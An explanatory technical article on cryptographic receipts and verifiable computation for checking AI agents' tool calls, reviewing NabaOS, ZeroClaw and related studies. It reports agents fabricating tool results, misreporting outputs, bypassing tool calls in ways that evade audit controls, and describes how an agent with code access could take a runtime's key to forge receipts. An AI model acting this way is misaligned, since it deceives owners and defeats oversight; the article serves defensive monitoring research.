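# Message-authentication receipts and zero-knowledge proofs for verifying AI agents' tool calls

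## Tool calls, and who might misreport them

An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools, which are software functions that search a mailbox, query a database, run a program or send a payment. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The person who set the task usually sees only the agent's written account of its tool calls, and that account can be wrong. An agent may describe a search it never ran or misreport what a search returned.

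Researchers have proposed two main kinds of cryptographic remedy. In the first, the software that runs the agent attaches a code to the record of every call, and only the holder of a secret key can produce that code. The second uses succinct proofs, which are short certificates that let a checker confirm a stated computation without repeating it. How useful either remedy is depends on which party might misreport and what that party controls.

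### The agent loop

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models. A language model produces text. The job of acting on that text falls to the runtime, the software that passes text to the model, executes the tool calls the model asks for, and returns the results. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the corresponding guide for OpenAI's models, sets out the same cycle:

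1. The runtime sends the model the user's request, together with a list of available tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The runtime reads the request and executes it, for instance by contacting the mail server.
4. The runtime adds the tool's output to the conversation, usually as text, and sends the conversation back to the model.
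5. The model either requests another tool or writes a final answer for the user.

The model generates the final answer as new text. It has the tool's output in its context and often reproduces that output correctly, but the basic loop has no step that compares the answer with it.

According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool calls go to functions that the application's developers wrote. These functions run on the application's side, as do the standard tools for shell commands and file editing. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers, and the application receives a report of what ran and what it returned.

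The operator controls the machines and software on which the agent runs. The owner is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Someone who runs an agent on a personal laptop is both. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that most users of personal agents rely on a third-party provider. The owner and the operator are then different parties and may have different interests.

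The deployment boundary contains everything the operator controls: the model's host, the runtime, its keys and its logs. An operator that rents a model over the internet does not control the model's host, but its runtime still writes every request to the model and handles every reply. The mail server is normally outside the boundary.

### One mailbox search, five questions

A small example from Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, serves for most of what follows. An owner asks an agent to look for messages from Alice. The search tool returns three. The agent tells the owner that there are five. Alternatively, the agent never searches at all and still answers five. The owner receives the same sentence in both cases. Basu points out that even a correct answer of this kind asks the user to trust several things that can fail separately. For checking purposes they come down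 to five questions:

1. Did the call happen?
2. With what input?
3. With what output?
4. Does the agent's report match the output?
5. Are any calls missing from the record?

Some agents often report tool results they never obtained. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools and counted the runs in which an agent reported a tool result without obtaining any tool output. The share of such runs ranged from zero for GPT-4o and one small open model to 42.5% for another small open model. These figures are lower bounds because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

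The runtime was partly to blame. Among the commercial models, 469 runs contained no executed call, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. Gurram's runtime gave priority to the final answer, so the run ended before the request executed. One open model issued tool calls in 61% of runs under this arrangement and in 93.5% under a standard function-calling interface. The rates show that the failure can happen without malice, but they come from one test set-up and from models that are no longer current, so they are a poor guide to how often present-day products fail.

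In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) call the same behaviour "tool bypass" and note that it evades security and audit controls. Such controls typically act on tool calls, and in this case the agent makes none.

The question about input is easy to overlook because a wrong input can still produce a genuine output. If the agent searched for Alicia, a truthful count of Alicia's messages is useless to the owner. Gurram tested this more generally by intercepting the first tool call of a run and replacing one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as a different city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers was 52.4% without the swap and 74.5% with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the odd result and repeat the call correctly.

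Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) provide the most recent evidence on whether agents' reports match their tools' output, in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs of four agents and graded the answers against known correct ones. Depending on the agent, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When the tool denied access, 15% of runs ended in a fabrication and 78% in an honest report of failure. When the tool returned truncated but plausible output, fabrications rose to 38%.

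In one of their examples, an agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The tool had returned only half of the rows, and 32,000 was the correct sum of that half, so a check of the agent's report against the tool's output would have passed. None of the five questions is about whether the output was true. If a mailbox tool returns three messages when the mailbox holds five, the record can still be flawless on every question.

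In other fabrications from the same experiments, the agent does seem to have misreported what its tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model to supervise the agent, together with code that looked for the answer's figures in the tool outputs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs.

The last question, unlike the others, concerns missing records. Suppose the agent searched the mailbox once and then forwarded two messages to a stranger. If only the search was recorded, the owner could have an accurate record and still not learn about the forwarding. A receipt is a cryptographically tagged record of one tool call. Coverage, which means that every call that happened has a receipt, is hard to achieve. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes receipts that the called service signs, and lists suppression, in which no receipt appears, among its open problems.

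### Hashes, MACs and signatures

Receipts use three standard tools. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* (2020), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains them in plain terms.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can practically work backwards from the value to the data. If the runtime stores a hash of the three messages, anyone can later hash the messages again and compare the values, which will differ if a word has changed. But the function uses no secret, so whoever alters the messages can also compute a new hash and replace the old one. NIST therefore advises against relying on a hash alone unless the risk of deliberate tampering is very low.

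With a message authentication code, or MAC, the issuer (the party that creates the receipt) computes a short tag from the record and a secret key. A checker who holds the same key repeats the calculation and compares tags. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* lists three approved general-purpose MACs, including HMAC, which builds the tag from a hash function. A MAC is useful because it is unforgeable. According to NIST's glossary, nobody without the key can feasibly find the tag for a new message, even after seeing the tags of other messages.

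Checking a MAC takes the same key as making one, so anyone who can check a tag can also produce it. If the operator and the owner share a key, a valid tag on "five messages" could have come from either of them, so it cannot settle a dispute in front of a third party. NIST also notes that a MAC reveals changes made after the issuer computes it, but not errors made earlier. If a runtime records "five" when the tool returned three, it will produce a valid tag on "five".

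A digital signature uses two keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key for checking them. Anyone with the public key can verify a signed receipt but can't use that key to sign one. Signatures take more computation than MACs. Like a MAC, a signature protects a record only after it is signed, since the holder of the private key can sign a false record as easily as a true one.

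### Four adversaries

How far a tag can be trusted depends on what a would-be forger can access. Four cases cover the possibilities, ordered from the least powerful forger to the most powerful.

The weakest adversary is a model that only writes text. Intentionally or not, it can invent a search, report a result of three as five, or make up a receipt number. It cannot execute anything, and the runtime's key has never been in its context. Basu's system, NabaOS, defends against this adversary by having the runtime issue MAC receipts.

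An agent that can run code on the runtime's machine may be able to get the runtime's key. Shell and file-editing tools execute on the application's side, so the agent can reach whatever those tools can reach. If that includes the key, the model effectively has it too. Basu's threat model excludes an attacker who obtains the key and leaves that risk to standard key management, so the protection depends on how well the operator has isolated the tools. Kaynar and colleagues limited the shell in their test environment to 24 commands, but one of them was python3, which runs programs in a general-purpose language.

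The next case is a compromised runtime, where an outsider has taken control of the software that executes the calls and writes the records, perhaps without the operator's knowledge. The attacker can use the key directly and decide which calls get a record. Figuera points out that, for agent logs in general, the code that misbehaves also writes the trace.

The strongest adversary is a dishonest operator, which Grigor and colleagues call the host. They assume it is fully malicious and limited only by its computing power and its inability to break standard cryptography. It may swap the model for another, tamper with inputs, invent outputs, suppress them, or show only the ones it likes. They cite reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

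A dishonest operator can do little to a single receipt that a compromised runtime cannot. But an honest operator who discovers a break-in can replace the key, warn the owner and compare other logs, while a dishonest one has no reason to do any of this and controls those logs too. An owner who runs the agent personally doesn't face a dishonest operator, which is one reason a scheme that suits a laptop may not suit a hosted service.

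### Which party is the prover

In verifiable computation, a prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and a verifier checks the evidence, ideally without redoing the work. A good scheme ensures that the verifier accepts honest claims and that a cheating prover can't get a false one accepted. Many schemes also limit what the verifier learns. Grigor and colleagues, for example, assume a verifier who follows the rules but would read the operator's passwords and private instructions if the evidence exposed them.

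In the mailbox case, the verifier is the owner or someone checking on the owner's behalf. The prover is harder to identify, because the claim that the search returned three messages passes through a model, a runtime and an operator before it reaches the owner. Published work differs on which of these it tests.

Basu calls NabaOS receipts unforgeable because the model has no access to the key. Figuera objects that the runtime is inside the agent's own trust boundary, so the receipts cannot defend against a compromised operator. They agree on how the receipts work but differ on who counts as the prover. Basu treats the model as the prover, so a valid tag is evidence that the runtime recorded a call. Figuera treats the whole deployment as the prover. Because the deployment holds the key, a valid tag then shows only that someone inside it, or someone who took the key from it, chose to create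 the tag.

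## How a MAC receipt works and what it proves

NabaOS, the agent runtime that Basu described in March 2026, tags a receipt for each tool call and compares the model's answer with those receipts. Tagging makes the receipts unforgeable, but the measured success at catching false reports comes almost entirely from the comparison, which needs a trustworthy record of calls but very little cryptography.

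### From tool call to trust level

A NabaOS receipt holds an identifier, a count of the results, a few facts extracted from the output, hashes, and an HMAC tag. For the mailbox search, the count would be three and the facts might include the senders' names.

According to *Introduction*, NabaOS's user documentation, the developer of a plugin (an add-on that gives the agent new tools) declares which output fields are included as facts in the receipt. For the sample weather plugin, those fields are temperature and wind speed. If the agent misreports the wind direction, the receipt has no fact to check the claim against.

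The whole process runs in this order:

1. The model requests a tool, and the runtime executes the call.
2. The runtime writes the receipt and computes its tag with a key that never enters the model's context.
3. The model writes its answer. Its instructions tell it to label each claim by where the claim came from.
4. A verification program looks up the receipts and compares the claims with the counts and facts in them.
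5. The program assigns a trust level: fully verified, mostly verified, partial, unreliable or ungrounded.
6. The runtime delivers the answer, adds a warning or blocks it, depending on a policy file for that agent.

The labels in the third step come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the sources of knowledge. Basu uses five categories: direct tool output, inference, external testimony, absence, and ungrounded opinion. "There are three messages from Alice" is direct tool output. "There are no messages from Bob" is a claim of absence, which a receipt with a count above zero would contradict. "Alice is worried about the deadline" is a reasonable inference.

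The categories let the system keep useful inferences without presenting them as facts. In Basu's medical example, an agent reports a blood pressure of 120/80 and adds that this suggests low cardiovascular risk. Because the inference can't match a receipt exactly, as the reading should, a checker with only two verdicts would have to approve it as a measurement or reject it as an invention.

An extra check for agents that carry out long web tasks fetches cited pages again and repeats computations. It adds 200 to 500 milliseconds, which Basu considers too slow for interactive use.

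### The unforgeability game

The tag itself is standard cryptography. Dang, in *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, the NIST standard, combines a secret key with any approved hash function of the usual iterative kind. Write H for the hash function, K for the key (adjusted to a fixed length) and m for the message. The tag is

HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed public constants. With SHA-256 as the hash function the tag is 256 bits long, so a single blind guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

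Cryptographers define "unforgeable" by means of a game between a challenger, who holds the key, and an adversary, who does not. Course slides from the University of Oxford give the standard version:

1. The challenger generates a secret key k.
2. The adversary submits messages of its choice and receives the correct tag on each. Call the set of submitted messages Q.
3. The adversary outputs a message m and a tag t.
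4. The adversary wins if t is a valid tag on m under k, and m is not in Q.

A MAC is secure if every adversary with a realistic amount of computing time wins with only negligible probability. (The technical name is existential unforgeability under an adaptive chosen-message attack.)

The security definition for a MAC lets the adversary choose the messages because, according to lecture notes from George Mason University, the designer cannot know which messages and tags a real attacker will see. This suits an agent fairly well, since the model picks the tools and writes the arguments, and so has considerable influence over what the runtime tags. In some systems the model also reads the tags, but neither this nor its influence over the records helps it tag a new one.

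Two features of the game matter for receipts. The first is that m must be new. A model that cites the genuine receipt from this morning's search as proof of a search this afternoon has therefore not committed a forgery under the definition. A check other than the MAC has to detect that the receipt belongs to a different call.

The challenger also tags whatever it receives, true or false, so a runtime can put a valid tag on a wrong count.

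### From a missing receipt to a false claim

Basu argues that the model cannot make a valid receipt because it does not have the key. Basu concludes that if the model claims a call that has no valid receipt, the claim is false.

Whether the model lacks the key depends on the deployment, not on HMAC. A model that only writes text lacks it, but an agent that can run programs next to the runtime may be able to get it, a risk that Basu leaves out of scope. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) presents a tool for signing receipts and checking agents' prose, and warns that a recorder running inside the agent's process shares memory and environment variables with the agent runtime. Maxwell considers such a recorder good enough for a well-behaved agent that hallucinates, but moves the key into a separate process for agents that behave worse.

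Given that premise, the second step is sound. It is just what the unforgeability game guarantees.

The third step also requires coverage, meaning that the runtime issues a receipt for every call it executes. Unforgeability shows only that a receipt with a valid tag came from the runtime. The argument about false claims infers from a missing receipt that no call took place, and this inference holds only with coverage. A MAC can't provide coverage, which depends on how the developers built the runtime. If one code path executes a tool without writing a receipt, an honest report of that call looks exactly like a fabrication.

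If coverage holds, the owner can use a valid receipt to answer the first three questions (whether the call happened, with what input, and with what output), but only if they trust the runtime. The verification program checks whether the agent's report matches the output, and the tag adds only some confidence that nobody has altered the record.

Basu writes that the tag protects the result count and the extracted facts, but the paper's formula for the HMAC input includes neither. A tag covers only the data that goes into it, so if the formula is taken literally, someone who can edit stored receipts but has no key could change a count of three to five and the tag would still be valid. A checker who still had the full tool output could recount the results, but the count in the receipt would then be redundant.

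This may be just a slip in the write-up, and it makes no difference against a model that only writes text, because such a model cannot edit stored receipts. But that model is the adversary Basu has in mind, and if it cannot tamper with the receipts at all, they may not need tags.

### What the tag adds to a list

NabaOS could run the same check without the HMAC by keeping a plain list of executed calls in its own memory. If the model's output reported a search that never ran, the runtime would find no search in the list and flag the claim. The model can't write to the list, so this check would be no easier to evade than the HMAC version.

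In Basu's description, NabaOS detects both fabricated calls and false claims of "nothing found" by looking up receipts. A fabricated call refers to a receipt identifier that does not exist, and the receipt for a false "nothing found" shows a count above zero. Basu's benchmark has six error types, and none of them is tampering with a stored receipt, so a plain list with the same fields should have scored about the same.

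Maxwell's experiments provide some indirect evidence for this. Maxwell compared a checker that verifies signed receipts with general-purpose language models acting as judges, which received the executed calls as ordinary text in their prompts. On 60 test conversations, the checker was right 76.7% of the time and the best judge, a 12-billion-parameter model, was right 80.0% of the time, a difference well within chance. The judge was slower and needed a graphics card, but using an unsigned list did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

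A tag becomes useful once a receipt leaves the place where the issuer can protect it. A runtime might store receipts in a database that other programs can edit, or pass them through the model's context and later need to check whether the text that comes back is genuine. It might also need to check a record without having kept its own copy. In each case, the tag lets a key holder detect changes made by someone without the key. When the same process issues a receipt and checks it from its own memory, the MAC adds almost nothing.

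### The benchmark

Basu tested NabaOS on NyayaVerifyBench, a set of 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each scenario contains a user's request, the tool output and an agent's answer. In the test cases, Basu inserted an error into the answer. Basu created wrong facts by changing a sender's name or a stock price, false absences by changing the answer to "no results found" when the tool had returned something, and invented sources by adding a link to a page the agent had never fetched.

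The requests and answers were in four languages, but the tool output was the same in all of them. Three annotators marked which claims were factual and which receipts supported them, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Basu reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the inserted errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios, adding about 12 milliseconds per answer. The next best method, a small classifier trained on features of the answer's text, caught 68% with 10% false alarms. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences caught 45% and took three to five seconds. Comparing answers with tool output by similarity of meaning caught 52% but raised false alarms on 18% of clean scenarios, because correct paraphrases often looked like mismatches.

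The rates by error type are more informative. The last two rows show the average of the six types and the overall rate Basu reports.

| Inserted error | NabaOS | Trained classifier | Asking twice | Text patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% | 38% | 20% |
| Nothing found, when something was | 91.3% | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% | 41% | 30% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% | 52% | 45% |
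| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 72% | 55% | 15% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% | 48% | 12% |
| Average of the six | 87.2% | 65.7% | 44.8% | 24.5% |
| Reported overall | 91% | 68% | 45% | 35% |

The tables imply different overall rates for NabaOS. The six error types are equally frequent in the benchmark, so the overall rate should equal their average, which is about 87%, not 91%. The rates by language (92.8% for English, 91.5% for Spanish, 90.1% for Hindi and 88.7% for Chinese) do average about 91%. If both breakdowns cover the same scenarios, they cannot both be right. The two figures for the text-pattern baseline are further apart, at 24.5% and 35%. NabaOS leads by a wide margin on either figure, but the headline rate is less reliable than its precision suggests. The abstract is also confusing because it compares a rate of 94.2% with a cryptographic alternative, although that rate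 covers only invented tool calls.

The system missed nearly 6% of invented calls, even though Basu calls their detection deterministic. Looking up an identifier is deterministic, so the misses most likely happen before the lookup, when software has to recognise a claim in the model's prose and pair it with a receipt.

Basu also found that claims were more often correct at higher trust levels. Claims in "fully verified" answers were correct 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% in "mostly verified" answers, 82.5% in "partial" ones and 23.4% in "unreliable" ones. Ungrounded claims, which had no tool evidence for or against them, were correct 71.2% of the time. Most of the errors in "fully verified" answers occurred because the tool itself had returned false information.

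That last point limits how far the 98.7% applies to other settings, because the figure reflects how often tools were wrong in this benchmark. An answer that follows correctly from a broken tool's output, like the revenue total in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, could match its receipt and still earn a high trust level.

Basu acknowledges three remaining weaknesses. The benchmark is synthetic, and real errors may be subtler or occur in different proportions. A receipt contains only counts and selected facts, so a cleverly worded paraphrase can distort the tool's output without contradicting them. NabaOS also relies on the model to label its own claims. Claude models followed the labelling instruction 92% of the time and open models 85%. When a model did not follow it, NabaOS treated its claims as ungrounded.

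Self-labelling is also the part most vulnerable to a dishonest model. A model that labelled every inference as direct tool output would defeat much of the protection against inferences stated as fact, and Basu acknowledges that training could produce such a model. The checks for invented calls and wrong counts would still work because they don't depend on the labels.

### Matching prose to receipts outside the benchmark

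Maxwell's 60 conversations are a small but harder test of the same idea. Two open models made tool calls through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call. Some calls succeeded. In others, Maxwell made the tool return an error, reject the arguments or crash partway through. The checker looked for claims to have completed an action, such as sending a message or changing a file, and tried to match each one to a receipt for a successful call on the right target. It did not check counts or facts, so it covers only part of what NabaOS is designed to check.

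The checker caught 25 of the 26 answers that made unsupported claims, but it also wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 sound answers (38%). About half of these false alarms involved tools with unfamiliar names, such as one for running database queries. In the others, the agent had honestly reported that it attempted something but failed, and the checker did not connect the two halves of the sentence.

Maxwell also ran the checker without the receipts. It still caught 25 of 26 false claims, but false alarms rose to 24 of 34 true claims. In this experiment, the receipts helped the checker clear true claims but did not help it catch more false ones. Without any record of calls, the checker had to suspect every statement that something had been done.

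False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose one answer in ten contains a false claim. At the rates Basu reports, about 72% of flagged answers would contain one. At the rates from Maxwell's live test, only about 22% would. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each leads to one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt stored data. That is reasonable if the software handles retries on its own, but less so if a person has to read every warning.

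The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since the tasks, models and error types all differ. Maxwell's checker did better on a separate set of 250 prepared examples, wrongly flagging 10% of sound answers, which suggests that live tool use is harder. Maxwell, citing NabaOS's public code repository, also writes that NabaOS does not check prose against receipts, whereas Basu's paper presents that check as central to the system. The paper and the public code may have diverged.

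### ZeroClaw's receipts

ZeroClaw, another open-source agent runtime, has adopted the receipt but not the checker. *feat(agent): HMAC tool execution receipts for hallucination detection* (singlerider, 2026), which ZeroClaw merged on 20 April 2026, credits Basu's paper and adds the code that makes and verifies tags.

ZeroClaw's *Tool Receipts*, the project's documentation, explains the mechanism. When the main process starts, it generates a 256-bit key and keeps it in memory only. After each tool call it computes

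receipt = HMAC-SHA256(key, tool name ‖ arguments ‖ result ‖ timestamp)

and appends the tag and timestamp to the result that the model reads. This takes less than a millisecond. The input is more thorough than the one Basu printed: the result is part of it, so any change to the count or the facts would break the tag. (An earlier step removes passwords and similar secrets from the result, and the tag covers the cleaned version.)

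The model sees every receipt and may repeat it to the user, but it cannot produce a valid one for a new call. Twelve unit tests by singlerider confirm this by giving the verifier altered results, altered arguments, wrong keys and made-up receipts, all of which it rejects. These tests cover only the MAC, and ZeroClaw has published no detection rate for false reports by agents.

The feature did nothing for about two weeks because the first merge left out the code that would switch it on. *feat(agent,config): activate HMAC tool receipts* (singlerider, 2026) acknowledges that no receipt had ever been issued, although the documentation described a working system. The fix went in on 5 May 2026, but receipts remain off by default.

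Even with receipts turned on, several kinds of real tool call produce none. Agents started from the command line don't issue them, because the feature covers only messaging channels. Neither do sub-agents that work in the background after the main reply has gone out. According to the documentation, every invocation gets a receipt, including blocked ones, but singlerider notes that the code makes one only when a tool executes. A missing receipt therefore doesn't prove that no call was made or that the model lied.

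ZeroClaw's own list of what receipts don't do is longer than the usual small print:

- They do not stop the model from saying things unrelated to any tool call.
- They do not make the model use a tool when it should have looked something up.
- They do not survive a restart, which replaces the key.
- They do not separate conversations. Every channel and conversation in the process shares one key.
- They do not cover the earlier conversation, so someone could alter it without invalidating later receipts.
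- They do not establish that a call should have been allowed.

When other developers reviewed the repair, one asked whether each conversation should have its own key, as the word "session" in the documentation implied. singlerider kept one key for the whole process and changed the documentation to match, because forgery between conversations was outside the threat model. That choice is defensible against a model that invents tool results, but no one can tell from a valid tag which conversation the call took place in.

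ZeroClaw's documentation lists as shipped the features that generate receipts, include them in tool results, logs and replies, and instruct the model to repeat them. There is also a function to verify a receipt. The documentation's opening says that the runtime detects mismatches, but the list of shipped features does not include an automatic comparison of the model's answer with its receipts. ZeroClaw also does not describe anything like Basu's claim categories or trust levels.

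If the operator turns the display on, the user sees a short block after the reply. In the documentation's example, an agent reports that it is 16°C and sunny in Istanbul, and the block lists the weather tool's name, a timestamp and a string of about forty characters. The block contains neither the arguments nor the result. A user who trusts the runtime learns that the weather tool ran, but can't use the string to check whether it ran for Istanbul or returned 16°C.

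According to ZeroClaw's documentation, third parties cannot verify receipts because only the runtime holds the key. An owner or auditor therefore cannot check them, and after a restart the operator cannot check the old ones either. ZeroClaw plans a permanent database of receipts but no way to verify them across restarts, so most of the tags in it would eventually be impossible for anyone to check.

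## Who holds the secret key in verifiable computation

ZeroClaw's receipts help only someone who trusts the party that holds the key. Well before AI agents, cryptographers worked on a similar problem, in which someone with a weak device hands a long computation to a powerful machine and wants to confirm the answer without repeating the work. Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan point out in *How to Delegate and Verify in Public* (2012) that a quick wrong answer frees computing time for other customers, so the machine's owner may have a reason to cheat.

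The resulting schemes protect the device against a dishonest machine, but in many of them the protection depends on a secret the machine does not have.

### Four algorithms and a cheating worker

The standard definition goes back to Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009), in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*. A client wants to know the value of a function F on an input x. A worker, who plays the part of the prover, computes it and returns the answer with evidence. A scheme consists of four algorithms:

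1. KeyGen takes F and a security parameter λ, which sets the length of the keys. It outputs a secret key SK, which the client keeps, and an evaluation key EK, which goes to the worker.
2. ProbGen takes SK and x. It outputs an encoded input σ for the worker and a check value V, which the client keeps.
3. Compute takes EK and σ. The worker runs it to obtain an encoded answer π.
4. Verify takes SK, V and π. It outputs either an answer y or the symbol ⊥, which means that the client rejects.

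The scheme is complete if an honest worker's answer always passes and decodes to F(x). Soundness, as with the unforgeability of a MAC, needs a game. This time the worker is the adversary:

1. The challenger runs KeyGen and gives EK to the worker.
2. The worker picks any input x and receives the encoded input σ.
3. The worker returns any π it likes.
4. The worker wins if Verify accepts and outputs a y that differs from F(x).

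A scheme is sound if, for every worker with a realistic amount of computing time,

Pr[ y ≠ ⊥ and y ≠ F(x) ] ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in λ.

In the security game for verifiable computation, a worker breaks soundness by getting a wrong output accepted, such as "five" when F(x) is three. Whether a message is true doesn't matter in the MAC game.

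The client also needs to save effort, since otherwise it could compute F(x) itself. In the scheme by Gennaro and colleagues, checking an answer takes time proportional to the answer's length, however long the computation was. Generating the keys takes about as much work as computing F once, but the client can reuse them for many inputs.

### A one-time MAC in numbers

The security of a message authentication code (MAC) depends on its key. *From Secrecy to Soundness* (Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, 2010) uses a one-time MAC, whose key protects a single message. Such a MAC has error ε if a forger who sees one message and its tag has at most an ε chance of producing a valid tag for a different message. The forger may have unlimited computing power, and the probability is over the random choice of key.

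Let the key be two numbers a and b, each chosen at random from 0 to 100, and let the tag on a message m be

tag = a·m + b mod 101,

where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the client picks a = 17 and b = 5. The message "3" then has the tag 17 × 3 + 5 = 56.

A forger who has seen this tag wants to change the message to 5. The forger knows that 3a + b leaves the remainder 56, but 101 different keys satisfy that equation, one for each value of a. Four of them are:

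| a | b | Tag on 3 | Tag on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 53 | 56 | 58 |
| 17 | 5 | 56 | 90 |
| 100 | 59 | 56 | 54 |

The tag on 5 is 56 + 2a mod 101. As a runs from 0 to 100, the tag takes every value from 0 to 100 exactly once, so all 101 tags are equally likely. The forger's chance is therefore 1 in 101, and a faster computer does not improve it.

Someone who has the key computes 17 × 5 + 5 = 90 and is done.

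The key can safely authenticate only one message, because a second tag would reveal it. From the tags 56 and 90, anyone can work out that 2a = 34, so a = 17 and b = 5. An HMAC key can authenticate many messages, but HMAC is also secure only if the forger doesn't have the key.

### What each scheme hides from the worker

Applebaum and colleagues build a complete scheme from a one-time MAC. The difficulty is that the worker has to return a tag on the right answer without learning the key. They solve it with a randomised encoding, which is a scrambled version of a computation that reveals the result and nothing else. The steps are:

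1. The client picks a fresh MAC key k. It sends the worker x, together with a randomised encoding of the tag on F(x) under k.
2. The worker computes y = F(x) in the ordinary way, decodes the tag z, and returns both.
3. The client computes the tag on y with its own copy of k and accepts if the result equals z.

Suppose the client sends a batch of messages and asks how many are from Alice. The correct answer is 3, and the key is the one above. The worker decodes the tag 56. To pass off 5 as the answer, it would need the tag 90, but nothing it has received makes 90 more likely than any other number.

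Applebaum and colleagues prove that a cheating worker succeeds with probability at most ε + ε′, where ε measures how much the encoding leaks and ε′ is the error of the MAC. With a perfect encoding and the toy MAC, this bound is about 1%, and a realistic MAC would make it negligible. Their proof turns a worker that cheats successfully into a MAC forger. The forger obtains one genuine tag on F(x), uses it to simulate the encoding, gives the simulated encoding to the worker, and submits the worker's false answer as a forgery. The argument works only if the worker learns nothing about k beyond the tag.

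In an older approach, the client sends its real question along with a dummy question whose answer it already knows, hides which is which, and rejects if the dummy's answer is wrong. A cheating worker who cannot tell them apart gets caught half the time, so the client needs about 20 repetitions to reduce the risk of missing the cheating to one in a million, while the MAC needs only one run.

The scheme by Gennaro and colleagues came slightly earlier and uses a garbled circuit, which scrambles a computation so that someone can run it without seeing the values inside. For each bit of the output, the client picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. An honest run gives the worker one string from each pair. To flip a bit, the worker would have to guess the string it never saw. The client's secret key includes both strings, so anyone who had the key could return whichever answer they preferred.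 The scheme adds fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, so that the client can reuse one garbled circuit for many inputs.

In both of these schemes the client has x when it asks its question. *Fully Homomorphic Message Authenticators* (Gennaro and Wichs, 2013) deals with a client who no longer has the data. Suppose the client tags every message in an archive, uploads the archive with its tags, and deletes the local copy. Later the client asks how many messages are from Alice. The server runs the counting program on the messages and a matching procedure on the tags, and returns "3" with a short new tag. The client checks the new tag with the secret key, which the server never has, and does not need the messages.

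An ordinary MAC cannot certify a count of messages, because its tags authenticate only the messages themselves. The new tag certifies that "3" is the output of a specific program on specific data. A tag for data the owner never authenticated also counts as a forgery.

In the construction, the tag on a single bit consists of n encrypted values, and the secret key marks a random subset S of the n positions:

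1. Outside S, each position holds an encryption of the real bit. Inside S, each holds an encryption of 0 that the owner can recreate later from the key.
2. The server runs the program on all n positions. The encryption hides which positions belong to S.
3. The owner recreates the positions in S, runs the program on them, and checks that the results match the server's exactly. The owner then decrypts the other positions and checks that each one gives the claimed answer.

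To pass off a false result, the server has to change every position outside S and leave every position inside S unchanged. This requires guessing S, which has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success, or less than one in a million with 20 positions.

In the scheme's basic form, the owner's check takes about as much work as the computation itself, so the scheme saves communication and storage but not computing. A version that adds succinct proofs makes checking fast. The owner must also tag the data in advance. New mail that reaches the server from outside has no tag, so for tool calls the scheme would suit a fixed archive better than a live mailbox.

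Gennaro and Wichs also let a group of users share one key, but the users must trust one another because any member could forge a result that the others would accept.

### What a rejection gives away

In the soundness game above, the worker gets one attempt and does not learn whether the client accepted. In practice a worker often finds out, because the client complains, sends the task again or stops paying. Agent software can also reveal the result, since the agent has to retry when Maxwell's checker rejects an answer.

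Chung, Kalai and Vadhan write in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2010) that several secret-key schemes, including the one by Gennaro and colleagues, are sound only until the worker learns that the client has rejected a result. Parno and colleagues report concrete attacks on earlier schemes, using only the client's decisions to accept or reject results.

Each verdict depends on the secret, so it can reveal something about the secret. In the toy MAC, a rejected guess for the tag on 5 rules out one of 101 possibilities. After 50 rejections, the next guess succeeds with probability 1 in 51. HMAC's tags are 256 bits long, so even a billion rejections rule out almost none of the possible tags. This leak is therefore not a practical problem for receipts checked with HMAC.

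In other schemes, a verdict can reveal much more. Gennaro and Wichs prove their construction secure against a server that sees any number of tags but no verdicts. They also show that if the server can submit altered tags and see the verdicts, it can recover all of S after n verdicts and then forge. In the example with 20 positions, 20 verdicts would raise the server's chance of forging from less than one in a million to near certainty.

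Researchers have found several ways around this:

- The client can keep its verdicts secret, or stop using the keys after the first rejection.
- The client can generate new keys after each rejection. This is expensive in the original scheme. Chung and colleagues make it cheaper by moving most of the setup work to a worker, at the cost of a four-message exchange. They also describe a version that prepares new keys in the background, which works as long as errors are infrequent.
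- The client can plan for a limited number of verdicts. Gennaro and Wichs show that n + q positions protect against q verdicts, so a client that wanted n = 128 and expected 1,000 verdicts would need 1,128 encrypted values for every tagged bit.

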